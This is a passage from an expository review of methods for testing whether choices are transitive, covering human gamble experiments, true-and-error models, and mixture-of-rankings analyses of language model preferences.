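In 2014, Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober, who had been part of Regenwetter's team, calculated Bayes factors for Tversky's participants and for several replications, including a new one with 29 people. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by its probability under another. According to Ranyard and colleagues, the pair compared each transitivity condition with a model that allows any choice probabilities, and found strong evidence against the weak condition for six of Tversky's eight participants and against a mixture of rankings for three.

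One of those three was participant 1, whose p-value for the mixture was 0.34. The two results are compatible because the significance test is lenient. A participant passes if even one mixture of rankings could plausibly have produced the data, and participant 1's choices are close to the edge of the polytope. The Bayes factor takes the whole polytope into account. If all choice probabilities are equally plausible at the start, the polytope has about 5% of the total probability, and a Bayes factor of 10 to 1 against it reduces that to about 0.5%.

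Ranyard and colleagues went further and fitted a model of how such violations arise, which Ranyard, Taylor and colleagues had introduced in 2020. It assumes that people weigh the difference in prize against the difference in probability, and that the balance shifts steadily as the gambles get further apart:

P(larger prize) = F(a₀ + a₁d),

where d is the number of steps between the gambles and F is the logistic function. For participant 1 the best-fitting values are a₀ = 2.52 and a₁ = −0.98. They give 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% for gambles one, two, three and four steps apart, which is close to the observed choices in all ten pairs. The model can also describe transitive choosers, since the larger prize wins at every distance if the sum never changes sign between one step and four.

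Ranyard and colleagues used Tversky's data and four replications to compare this gradual model with a noisy version of Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, in which the preference flips abruptly at a threshold. Full data exist for 90 people, some of whom had passed a screening for cycles. For 41 of the 90, there was strong Bayesian support for one of the two models in a form that violates the weak condition. The same was true of 31 of the 77 people in the three studies without screening. The gradual model did better than the threshold model for most of the 41. So people may well choose in the cycles that Tversky predicted, but usually by weighing both attributes rather than ignoring one.

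Researchers can also predict these violations from people's other choices. In two of the replications, participants also chose under time pressure or among a second set of gambles. Ranyard and colleagues used those choices to predict who would violate the weak condition in the main task. Their Bayesian analysis supported a violation for 10 of the 16 people they expected to violate it, and for 5 of the other 31.

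Sampling error would not carry over from one task to another like this, so chance is a poor explanation for the group as a whole. But many of them could still have a stable mixture of rankings. Someone who sometimes cares more about the prize and sometimes more about the chance of winning could violate the weak condition in both tasks while having a ranking at every moment. The better evidence against a mixture is the 27 people for whom the best-supported model also violates the triangle inequality. Only one of the 27 was in the Regenwetter team's experiment, which helps to explain why that team and Ranyard's reached different conclusions.

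Other attempts to produce cycles have had mixed results. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, list several failures to replicate Tversky's pattern, including Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. They also tried a different route to a cycle, using three gambles:

- A pays $96 with a 90% chance, $14 with 5% and $12 with 5%.
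- B pays $96 with a 90% chance and $12 with 10%.
- C pays $96 with an 85% chance, $90 with 5% and $12 with 10%.

A is plainly at least as good as B whatever happens, and B is at least as good as C. Yet in earlier experiments about 70% of undergraduates chose C over A, probably because C seems to offer two ways of winning a large prize. Anyone who makes that choice but gets the two simpler comparisons right prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Birnbaum and colleagues concluded that very few people, if any, truly had these cyclic preferences. Birnbaum had more success finding cycles with the gambles that Butler and Pogrebna designed in 2018, which pay one of three equally likely amounts.

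The newest work returns to pooled data. Si tested whether differences between people could explain violations of the strong condition in two experiments, one on snacks and one in which people judged how similar images were. In both, these differences explained the data well without any pair being harder to compare than another. They cannot explain every possible result, such as probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 for x over y, y over z and x over z, which a single person who finds x and z hard to compare could produce. Si also had to deal with a new form of Iverson and Falmagne's problem, because the standard bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by redrawing from the data, fails at the boundary of the permitted region.

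### Designing a test for a noisy chooser

A researcher who tests a language model by sampling its answers faces the same statistical problems as one who studies human choices, including the boundaries and the trade-off between errors and repetitions.

All the constraints should be tested together, because ten separate tests at the 5% level give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent, and the usual correction makes real violations harder to detect. Some animal studies made the opposite mistake of testing one cycle and ignoring the rest. With five options there are 20 possible cyclic triads, and a chooser may show any of them. A researcher whose theory predicts one particular cycle can gain statistical power by testing for that cycle alone, but the result is then more about the theory than about transitivity in general.

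A noisier chooser needs more repetitions. Twenty answers per pair are plenty for someone who errs 10% of the time but far too few for someone who errs 30%. People get tired after a few hundred questions, and their choices drift. Birnbaum and colleagues found that participants chose the worse gamble less and less often as the study went on, although the standard tests assume constant probabilities. A language model that starts each question in a new conversation has neither problem, so collecting 200 answers per pair is practical for a short list of options.

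The options themselves matter at least as much. Tversky tried two variations of his gambles on 36 new students. In the original set, 13 students showed the circular pattern. When he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, only 6 did, and when he reduced the gaps between the prizes, 8 did. All three sets were based on the same theory, so changing the spacing alone was enough to reduce the number of apparent violators. A test whose options weren't designed to produce cycles could easily fail to detect a decision rule that can produce them.

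Researchers should report a test's power to detect the specific violations they have in mind, such as a circular preference with a 20% error rate, as well as its average power. Si's approach adds a useful check by comparing how often a model fits the real data with how often it would fit random data. A mixture of rankings does well on this comparison with five options, because random data would rarely fit it. With three options, the mixture covers two thirds of the possible choice probabilities, so a good fit is weak evidence that the chooser has any ranking.

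## Same proportions, different preferences

More repetitions make a choice proportion more precise, but even exact proportions can leave the preferences behind them unknown. Suppose someone chooses each option half the time in every pair. They may be indifferent among all the options, or they may follow a firm ranking half the time and its reverse the other half. If they are indifferent, they lose nothing when a stranger chooses for them. If they switch between rankings, they have a best and a worst option on every occasion, so the stranger's choice could leave them worse off.

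### Five ways to choose x over y 70% of the time

Proportions further from 50% can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a language model chooses x over y, y over z and x over z 70% of the time each. The majorities follow the ranking xyz, so a utility model with that order predicts all three and has an accuracy of 100%. The proportions also meet the strong condition and the triangle inequality. Yet very different choosers produce them:

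- **Two opposite rankings:** follows xyz 70% of the time and zyx 30% of the time.
- **Five rankings:** follows xyz 40% of the time, and xzy, yxz, yzx and zxy 15% of the time each.
- **One ranking with mistakes:** always prefers x to y to z, but picks the wrong option in 30% of choices.
- **Thurstonian utilities:** draws utilities with means of 0.532 for x, 0.524 for y and 0 for z, and standard deviations of 0.01, 0.01 and 1.
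- **Mostly cycles:** follows xyz 40% of the time, prefers x to y, y to z and z to x 30% of the time, and has the opposite cycle 30% of the time.

The Thurstonian chooser's proportions are 71%, 70% and 70%, and the other choosers' match exactly. Its utility for z varies so much that z usually beats both x and y or loses to both, while x and y are so close that their tiny variances often reverse their order. Equal variances could not produce these proportions. To give 70% for both neighboring pairs, each gap between the means would have to be 0.524 standard deviations of the difference. The two gaps add up to 1.049, which predicts that x beats z 85% of the time.

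A longer list makes the Thurstonian imitation harder. Every pair stays between 70% and 72% only if each standard deviation is about a tenth of the next larger one, so with ten outcomes the largest is a billion times the smallest. A Thurstonian model fitted to a long list would therefore get many of the proportions wrong, though it could still predict the majority choice in every pair. But this poor fit would not show that there are two opposite rankings, because one ranking with a constant 30% error rate also gives 70% on every pair.

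A researcher cannot recover the mixture from the proportions, even knowing that the chooser always has a ranking and never makes mistakes. Three options have six possible rankings. Their weights add up to 100%, so five weights are free to vary, but there are only three proportions to determine them. When all three proportions are 70%, the weight of xyz can be anything from 40% to 70%, and the weight of its reverse can be anything from zero to 30%. With five options, there are 119 free weights and only ten proportions.

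The difference would matter to someone using the model. If it has one ranking and makes mistakes, asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer will usually recover its preference. If it adopts one of two opposite rankings for a whole conversation, the majority answer in three conversations out of ten will be the opposite of the one in the other seven.

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) illustrates the problem with two imaginary respondents. Each answers the same three questions in 100 blocks. A block is one complete round of the three questions, with unrelated questions in between.

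| Respondent | Preferences | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always transitive | ABC in 33 blocks, CAB in 33, BCA in 34 | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Always cyclic | A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 blocks; the opposite cycle in 34 | 66% | 66% | 34% |

The transitive respondent behaves like Jim's advisor, while the cyclic one never has a ranking. Both violate the weak condition and satisfy the triangle inequality. Birnbaum agreed with Regenwetter and colleagues that a transitive chooser can violate the weak condition, but objected that an intransitive chooser can satisfy the triangle inequality.

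Pooled choices can also satisfy the strong condition when most of the people are intransitive. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, describes a group in which a third of the people have a ranking, a third have a cycle and a third have the opposite cycle. Their pooled proportions are 2/3 for every pair, which satisfies the condition.

### What lopsided proportions rule out

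The ambiguity shrinks as choices become more one-sided. In the mixture model of Regenwetter and colleagues, the probability of choosing x over y is the total weight of the rankings that place x above y. If that probability is 99%, the rankings that place y above x have a total weight of 1%.

The choice rates for individual pairs also limit how much weight each full ranking can have. Suppose x beats y 99% of the time, and y beats z 99% of the time. Every ranking other than xyz reverses at least one of these pairs, so those rankings have a combined weight of at most 2%, and xyz has at least 98%. With five options and all four neighboring pairs at 99%, the corresponding ranking has at least 96%. With three options and both neighboring pairs at 70%, the guaranteed minimum is only 40%.

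Cycles must also be rare if x beats both y and z 99% of the time. One of the two possible cycles requires z over x and the other requires y over x, so each can have a weight of at most 1%. Allowing for random mistakes doesn't loosen these bounds, because mistakes pull proportions toward 50%, so the underlying preferences must be at least as one-sided as the choices.

A single one-sided pair is enough to limit the weight of a complete reversal. The reverse of a ranking flips every pair, so if a language model takes $500,000 over $10 in 99% of conversations, the reverse of its usual ranking can have a weight of at most 1%. A small sample gives a looser limit, since 20 identical answers out of 20 rule out only probabilities below 86% at the 5% level. But a complete reversal would flip all the easy pairs, so a researcher can pool the answers. Ten easy pairs with 20 identical answers each lower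 the largest plausible weight of the reverse to about 1.5%.

GPT-4o gave its more frequent answer about 90% of the time on average, so a nearly even mix of opposite rankings can't plausibly explain its choices over Mazeika and colleagues' whole list. But the order of two outcomes with similar utilities could still change from one conversation to the next without affecting the easy comparisons between either outcome and an asteroid or a large sum of money.

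### The true-and-error model

Birnbaum addresses this by looking at combinations of answers instead of separate proportions, and by asking each question twice within a block. In the true-and-error model, a respondent's preferences stay fixed within a block but may change between blocks. They need not be transitive. Each question has its own error rate e, below 1/2, and an error on one answer does not make an error on another more likely.

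Let p be the share of blocks in which the respondent truly prefers x to y. Then

- P(x both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- P(y both times) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²
- P(one answer each way) = 2e(1 − e)

A respondent can choose x twice by preferring it and making no error, or by preferring y and making two errors. To give different answers, the respondent must make exactly one error whichever option they prefer, so the last equation does not contain p. If 18% of the repeated questions get different answers, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 and e = 0.10. The other solution, e = 0.90, violates the assumption that e is below 1/2.

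This separates choosers whose proportions are identical:

| Chooser | x both times | y both times | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite rankings, 70% and 30% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| One ranking, 30% errors | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| Opposite rankings, 50% each | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Indifferent, tosses a coin | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The model can also be tested, because it predicts that changes from x to y are as common as changes from y to x. A clear difference between the two frequencies would be evidence against it.

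Detecting cycles takes three questions together. There are eight possible patterns of preference, six of them rankings and two of them cycles. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the error rates for the pairs x and y, y and z, and x and z. The probability of observing the cycle x over y, y over z, z over x in one round of questions is

P(cycle) = w(cycle)(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃) + w(xyz)(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃ + …,

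where w is the share of blocks in which the respondent truly has that pattern. A respondent with the cycle produces it by making no errors, and one with the ranking xyz produces it by making an error on the last pair only. The other six patterns contribute similar terms.

Asking all three questions twice gives 64 possible combinations of answers. The model has only ten free parameters, seven weights and three error rates, so it can fail to fit the data. If it fits, the researcher tests transitivity by setting the weights of both cycles to zero and checking whether the fit becomes significantly worse.

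Birnbaum illustrates the gain with invented data from 200 blocks, with each question asked once per block. The respondent chooses A over B 79.5% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 40.5%, which satisfies the triangle inequality with a value of 0.99. But the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A appears in 71 blocks, compared with about 55 if the choices were independent. A true-and-error model fits almost perfectly if the respondent's true preferences follow that cycle in 66% of blocks and the ranking ACB in 34%, with error rates of about 20%. No version of the model without cycles fits acceptably.

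### Are repeated choices independent?

Proportions contain all the useful information only if choices are independent and their probabilities stay constant. The statistical test Regenwetter and colleagues used relies on both assumptions, which Birnbaum checked on two data sets.

One came from the study by Birnbaum and Gutierrez, in which 327 people chose twice between each pair of five gambles like Tversky's. For one of the ten pairs, 71 people changed their answer, whereas about 146 would have done so if the two answers had been independent. The answers were not independent for any of the ten pairs, and the true-and-error model fitted all ten, with error rates from 4% to 13%.

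This is good evidence against treating a group as one random chooser, but it does not show that any individual's preferences changed. Some people like safe gambles and others like risky ones, so a person's answer helps predict their next one even if nobody changes their mind. Of the 183 most consistent participants, 141 had the same ranking and 17 had its exact reverse. Pooling their answers would produce a mix of opposite rankings, as if one person's ranking had changed between occasions.

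In the other check, Birnbaum compared each student's 20 rounds of choices among Tversky's gambles with one another, using data from the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds closer together in time were more alike. If closeness in time made no difference, at least 15 students would show this pattern only about 0.4% of the time. This suggests that the students' preferences drifted.

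Drift can completely reverse a ranking. Birnbaum shows that a gradual change in how someone weighs the chances of winning could change the ranking of those five gambles from ABCDE to BCADE, then to DCEBA and finally to EDCBA. In 2007, Birnbaum and Bahra reported a few people whose choices perfectly matched one ranking for at least two rounds of 20 questions and later perfectly matched the opposite ranking for at least two rounds.

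Birnbaum objected to the inference from proportions, but he agreed with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence against transitivity was "underwhelming". He did suspect that a few of Tversky's participants were truly intransitive. He and Gutierrez had estimated that only about 1% of people had a true cycle among three of their gambles. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* (2008), by Birnbaum and the economist Ulrich Schmidt, also used repeated questions to estimate errors and found that very few people repeated a cycle.

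### Where a block begins

Regenwetter, Dana, Davis-Stober and Ying Guo replied in 2011, in a paper that Guo (2018) reprints in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences*. Their first objection was practical. A strong test of transitivity needs at least five options, and five options allow 1,024 patterns of answers. Seeing each pattern 25 times on average would take 256,000 choices from one person, while estimating the ten proportions from 25 answers each takes 250 choices.

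They also objected that the method depends on knowing when preferences can change. In their example, a chooser always has circular preferences and makes no errors, but switches to the opposite cycle one question before the experimenter's first block ends:

| Block | Question | Preferences at the time | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b | a over b, b over c, c over a | a |
| 1 | b or c | a over b, b over c, c over a | b |
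| 1 | a or c | b over a, c over b, a over c | a |
| 2 | a or b | b over a, c over b, a over c | b |
| 2 | b or c | b over a, c over b, a over c | c |
| 2 | a or c | a over b, b over c, c over a | c |
| 3 | a or b | a over b, b over c, c over a | a |
| 3 | b or c | a over b, b over c, c over a | b |
| 3 | a or c | b over a, c over b, a over c | a |

The experimenter sees the ranking abc, then its reverse, then abc again. If they counted these patterns, they would conclude that the chooser was perfectly consistent and had two opposite rankings, when it never had a ranking.

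The reply conceded that intransitive preferences can pass a test based on proportions, and checked how much this affected its own data. It fitted a mixture of 111 preference patterns that rules like Tversky's lexicographic semiorder can produce, 104 of them intransitive. This mixture was compatible with the choices of 9 of the 18 students for Tversky's gambles and 11 of the 18 for the gambles with equal average payouts. A mixture of rankings also fitted many of these students' choices, so their proportions did not distinguish between the two accounts. But a mixture of only the 104 intransitive patterns failed for 15 of the 18 students in each set of gambles, so few of them could have been using such intransitive rules all the time.

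Birnbaum proposed two new tests of independence in 2012. One checks whether rounds of choices become less alike as the time between them grows, and the other checks whether the differences between rounds vary more than chance would produce. Both tests again indicated violations of independence in the data for Tversky's gambles.

Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter and Guo, disputed this in *Reply* (2013). They applied an established test that counts how often the answer to a question changes from one presentation to the next. Only 17 of 540 tests were significant, about 3%, when chance alone should produce about 5%. They also ran Birnbaum's tests on all three sets of gambles, and no student had significant results in every set.

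The 540 tests are weaker evidence for independence than they seem, because each covers only 20 answers to one question. If a student's probability of choosing x rose steadily from 60% to 80%, the expected number of changes would be 7.85, compared with 7.98 if it stayed at 70%. The standard error is about 2.2, so the test would almost never detect the drift. A test that combines all ten questions is more likely to detect it.

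The results of Birnbaum's tests also look different when the students are considered together rather than one at a time. In each set of gambles, each test was significant for between four and six of the 18 students, when about one would be expected by chance. Cha and colleagues objected that the tests' false-positive rates were unknown, but in their own simulations the rates were between 4.2% and 6.4% at the nominal 5% level, far too close to 5% to explain the excess. Independence was probably only approximately true in this experiment. Cha and colleagues allow for this possibility and argue that small departures from independence might not affect the conclusions about transitivity.

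Their criticism of the blocks is more persuasive. If preferences can change at any moment, a true-and-error model fits any data, so testing the model depends largely on the assumption that preferences change only between blocks. In the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, one pair of gambles came up for the second time before some other pairs had come up once. The students could not tell where one round ended and the next began.

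### Cycles behind transitive proportions

Birnbaum's later studies use data with repeated questions. The 2020 paper reanalyzed the choices of 100 people who answered each question about Butler and Pogrebna's 11 triples of gambles twice. In one triple, 26 people gave the same cycle both times, and the true-and-error model estimated that 51% truly had that cyclic preference. The evidence for cycles was convincing in three triples, and the average estimate over all 11 was 18%. The rule of picking the gamble more likely to win predicts cycles in the opposite direction.

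The 51% figure is uncertain because the true-and-error model fitted that triple poorly. People also ranked the gambles between the two rounds, which may have changed their preferences. But independent errors can't easily explain why 26 people repeated one particular cycle.

In a study reported in a December 2021 manuscript, Birnbaum used separate sessions as blocks. Each of 22 students completed 30 short sessions. Every question appeared twice per session, with the positions of the two gambles swapped. The students submitted one session before loading the next, so they could at least see the boundaries. Fourteen showed evidence of changing their preferences, and 21 of the 22 gave more similar answers in sessions that were closer together.

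One student's choices closely resemble the invented examples. In the early sessions, this student mostly preferred Y to X and X to Z in two of the four triples. In the last eight sessions, the student chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X every time in all four triples. Yet the proportions for the first triple over all 30 sessions satisfy the triangle inequality and even the strong condition. They were 55% for Y over X, 67% for X over Z and 100% for Y over Z.

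The true-and-error model did not fit this student well, but the repeated cycles are clear in the raw answers. Two others among the seven students with significant evidence of cycles also satisfied the triangle inequality perfectly. Proportions can therefore hide cycles in real people's answers as well as in invented examples, although most of the students seem to have had transitive preferences.

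### What one conversation could add

When a language model answers each question in a new conversation, its answers are close to independent, but they also don't come in blocks. The data show only the proportion of times the model chose each option. A researcher could group the answers into artificial blocks, but each combination of answers would appear about as often as multiplying the proportions predicts.

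Applying the true-and-error model to such data would be misleading. If a language model chooses x 70% of the time, two separate conversations will give different answers 42% of the time. The equations then return an error rate of 30% and a single preference that never changes. They would return the same result for any language model that chooses x 70% of the time, because separate conversations are independent.

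It is also unclear what it would mean for a language model's ranking to change when the model answers with its first token. Nothing random happens before that token is drawn, so the model can't switch rankings by chance, and a mixture of rankings only describes the probabilities. If the model reasons before answering, its reasoning might start with cost in one run and fairness in another, and each could lead to a different ranking. Earlier answers in a conversation could have the same effect.

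A researcher could look for this by asking about every pair of outcomes twice in one conversation, then repeating this in many new conversations. With five outcomes, each conversation would include 20 of these questions, in random order and with unrelated questions in between. The second time a pair came up, its two options would be in the opposite order. The results would show how often the language model contradicts itself, whether its answers within a conversation form a ranking, and whether that ranking changes between conversations.

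This design would avoid some of the difficulties with human respondents. If the researcher switches off any memory feature, nothing carries over from one conversation to the next, so the boundaries between blocks are real, though preferences could still change within a conversation. Collecting 256,000 choices, which seemed prohibitive for one person, is also manageable with a language model, since Mazeika and colleagues' procedure already collects roughly 179,000 answers from each model.

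The main confound is that the language model can see its earlier answers. Suppose it has a 70% chance of choosing x the first time and then repeats its answer. It will never contradict itself, so the true-and-error model will show firm preferences for x in 70% of conversations and for y in 30%, even though the language model has only a weak tendency to choose x and a habit of copying. Copying means the errors are no longer independent, because the language model repeats an accidental answer as reliably as a considered one.

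A language model can also make its choices transitive by copying from its earlier answers. After choosing x over y and y over z, it can work out that x over z is the consistent answer. Even if it picked its first answers at random, it could end every conversation with a perfect ranking. That ranking might guide the rest of the conversation, but it would not be evidence of a preference the model had before the questions.

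Researchers can measure this influence in ways that are impossible with people. They can compare a pair's proportion when the pair is the first question with its proportion later in a conversation. They can also edit the transcript to contain the opposite answers and see whether later choices follow the edited answers.

The researcher can also keep each answer hidden from the others. The language model first writes an opening passage, such as a discussion of what matters in choosing between the outcomes. The researcher then makes many copies of the conversation and asks one question in each. If different openings lead to opposite rankings, copies of the same conversation will agree with each other, and the disagreement will be between conversations. If the 70% comes from chance in each separate answer, two copies of the same conversation will disagree 42% of the time when asked the same question.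 The opening passage may itself create the ranking, so the researcher should also check whether the proportions over all openings match those from questions asked without an opening.

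## Testing one ranking against several in language models

Answers to separate comparisons cannot directly show whether a language model has one ranking or several, because one noisy ranking and a mix of several rankings can produce the same proportions of choices. Researchers can still compare the two accounts by making assumptions about the form of each ranking and checking which account better predicts new comparisons. Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young do this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* and conclude that language models are better understood as containing several rankings than as following one ranking with noise.

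*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers a language model's willingness to pay from its choices. It fits a single set of utilities, assuming that all the variation in one model's answers is sampling noise. Chawla and colleagues instead test that assumption.

### Seven models and four tasks

The study covers seven language models with downloadable weights, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model compares 50 items in each of four tasks:

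- **Jokes:** which of two jokes is funnier?
- **Moral dilemmas:** which of two people should a runaway car sacrifice? The items come from the Moral Machine experiment, and each combines a type of person, such as an executive, with a crossing signal.
- **City populations:** which of two US cities has more people?
- **Half-lives:** which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life?

The last two questions have correct answers, so disagreement about values cannot explain why a model's answers to them vary.

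Chawla and colleagues asked models repeatedly about all 1,225 pairs of fifty items, using four wordings and both presentation orders. Two of the wordings assigned a role, such as "a professional comedian with refined taste in humor". Random letters labeled the options. Some of the models reasoned before answering, but only the final choice counted.

### The strong-transitivity deficit

If each item has a single score and every choice adds the same kind of noise, the choice probabilities must meet the strong condition. Chawla and colleagues measure how far the observed proportions fall short of it. They first order the items by Borda count, which is an item's average share of wins against all the others. For any three items x, y and z in that order, the deficit is

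max(P(x over y), P(y over z)) − P(x over z),

or zero if this is negative. With proportions of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, the deficit is 0.2. The test statistic is the average over all 19,600 triples.

To find out how large a deficit chance alone would produce, Chawla and colleagues build a null model:

1. They fit a curve that predicts a pair's choice proportion from the gap between the two Borda counts. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls and gives 50% at a gap of zero.
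2. They treat the curve's predictions as the true probabilities and simulate 1,000 data sets, with as many answers per pair as the real one.
3. They count how many simulated data sets have a deficit at least as large as the real one.

For almost every model and task, the deficit was significantly larger than the null model predicts. Pooling the eight combinations of wording and order could have caused this, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test on each combination separately. The deficit still exceeded the prediction in all eight. The median excess for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas was 0.092, or about nine percentage points per triple. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations it was 0.0002, which is statistically significant but far too small to matter.

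The null model may also produce the smaller excesses. A gap in Borda counts is an imperfect substitute for a gap in scores, because two items that win nearly every comparison can have very different scores but similar Borda counts. Chawla and colleagues justify the substitution for scores that are close together. They do not report how often their test would reject data simulated from a single Bradley–Terry model.

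The letters used to label the items are a more serious concern. The published algorithm assigns each pair its two letters once, before varying the wording and order. If a model tends to pick "A" over "Q", that habit shifts the pair's proportion in the same direction in all eight conditions, while other pairs have other letters. Suppose a model has scores of 0.4 for x, 0.2 for y and 0 for z, and z's letter adds 0.6 to its score when z is compared with x. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, x beats y 55% of the time, y beats z 55% of the time, and z beats x 55% of the time. The model has one ranking, but its letter habit makes its majority choices form a cycle in every wording and order. Chawla and colleagues note that the test could be repeated with fixed labels, but they concentrated on wording and order.

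### What a failure of the strong condition rules out

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy the strong condition, and they count the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted among them. Their general claim is correct under their definition, in which the noise has the same distribution for every option. But Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance, and such a model has to meet only the moderate condition. The earlier Thurstonian example, with probabilities of 0.92, 0.52 and 0.56, has a deficit of 0.36. A large deficit therefore rules out a single score with uniform noise, but not the model in *Utility Engineering*.

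The study's second statistic is called MST, which often stands for moderate stochastic transitivity but here refers to a "multiplicative cycle residual". It apparently compares the product of the three probabilities around a triad in one direction with the product in the other. The two products are equal in a Bradley–Terry model but not in a Thurstonian model with separate variances, so this statistic does not settle the matter either.

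In the moral dilemmas, the strong condition could also easily fail for an ordinary reason. The same type of person can appear with different crossing signals, like the two bicycles that differ only in a bell. A model may find it easy to choose between two executives, one crossing legally and one illegally, and hard to choose between either of them and an old woman.

A reliable cycle among majority choices would be far stronger evidence against a single ranking, because in any Thurstonian model with independent draws, the option with the higher mean is chosen most of the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. They describe the last preference as strong.

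This cycle counts against a single ranking only if it is more than one striking case picked from 19,600 triads. All three majorities need to be distinguishable from chance, and the cycle needs to appear within a single wording and order, since pooling results across wordings or orders can create one. It should also persist when the option letters change. The cycle that Wasson and colleagues found in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 is better evidence in two of these respects, because it appears in each presentation order separately and involves no sampling error.

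### The mixture Bradley–Terry model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from several rankings. Their mixture Bradley–Terry model generates each answer in three steps:

1. Draw one of up to five components. Component k has weight πₖ and its own score θₖ for every item.
2. With probability αₖ, ignore the scores and toss a fair coin.
3. Otherwise, choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using that component's scores.

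The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

P(x over y) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) F(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y))],

where the sum runs over the components and F is the logistic function. The coin tosses are there because language models often refuse to make hard ethical choices, or state that they are picking at random.

Two components are enough to produce a cycle. Suppose one has a weight of 40% and always ranks a above b above c. The other has a weight of 60% and the reverse ranking, but follows it less consistently, with neighboring scores 1.5 apart. Together they choose a over b 51% of the time, b over c 51% of the time, and c over a 57% of the time. The larger component outweighs the smaller one only on the choice between a and c, where its scores are furthest apart.

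Choice proportions alone cannot identify an unrestricted mixture of rankings, but Chawla and colleagues restrict theirs. With five components, the mixture has 254 free parameters, which are estimated from 1,225 choice proportions. The prior also favors a few large components over many small ones. The fitting program uses only the total wins in each pair, not which answers came together, so recovering the components depends on the assumption that each one follows a logistic curve.

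One ambiguity remains even so. Take a component with a weight of 70% and its exact reverse with a weight of 30%, both without coin tosses. They give

0.7F(d) + 0.3(1 − F(d)) = 0.3 + 0.4F(d),

where d is the difference in scores. A single component that tosses a coin 60% of the time gives 0.3 + 0.4F(d) as well. The two are identical for every pair, so no amount of data can separate them, and the prior will tend to favor the single component. A model with a single fitted component may therefore still have two opposite rankings, unless its coin-toss rate is close to zero.

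To summarize a fit, Chawla and colleagues calculate the effective number of components:

exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ).

Two components with equal weights count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. The measure depends only on the weights, so two equally weighted components count as 2 even if they rank the items in the same order and differ only in the gaps between the scores.

Chawla and colleagues checked the method on synthetic data with one, two, three or five true components. With one component, the estimated scores matched the true ones almost perfectly. With five, the correlation fell to 0.95, and most of the errors were in the components with low weights. The method failed to recover the components when many had similar scores, or when coin tosses dominated. All the synthetic data came from the mixture model itself, so these checks do not show what the method would find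 in data from a Thurstonian model with unequal variances, or from a model with one ranking and a bias toward certain letters.

### How many components each model has

The table gives the effective number of components for each model and task. An asterisk marks a fit in which the sampling algorithm converged poorly.

| Language model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
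| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

Values near the ceiling of five, such as DeepSeek's 4.89, may mean that no small number of rankings describes the answers well.

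On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B's single component ranks saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. Human answers, which Chawla and colleagues took from the original Moral Machine data, split into three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, has a correlation of 0.68 with Gemma 4's ranking. The second, with 26%, ranks saving doctors and executives above saving children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, is unrelated to Gemma 4's ranking.

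This split is plausible because many people with different views contributed to the data. The components of Gemma 3 12B are harder to interpret. One favors sparing a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller, which matches neither of the two main human components.

The number of components also depends heavily on the task. Gemma 4 has one component for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes, so the count does not measure how many value systems a model has in general.

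Questions of fact also produce several components. In two components with a combined weight of 41%, DeepSeek ranks Denver third among the 50 cities by population, but in its largest component Denver comes 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the competing values they see in the moral dilemmas. But they fit the same statistical model to both tasks, and the estimates don't show whether a component reflects a value or a mistake. A component in the moral dilemmas could just as well come from repeatedly misreading who is crossing legally.

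### Whether the mixture explains the violations

The best evidence for the mixture is its performance on pairs left out of the fitting. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the models to four groups at a time, and predicted the choice proportions in the fifth. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin tosses. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas.

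This test is more demanding than held-out accuracy because it compares proportions instead of majorities. It also protects against overfitting, since extra parameters do not automatically improve predictions for new pairs. The result is compatible with the high accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman obtained with single utility models, because that accuracy concerns only majorities.

But the comparison includes only Bradley–Terry models. A Thurstonian model with separate variances might have predicted the held-out proportions just as well. Chawla and colleagues list two other sources of intransitive choices, comparisons along several dimensions and correlated noise, but test neither. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish correlated noise from several components.

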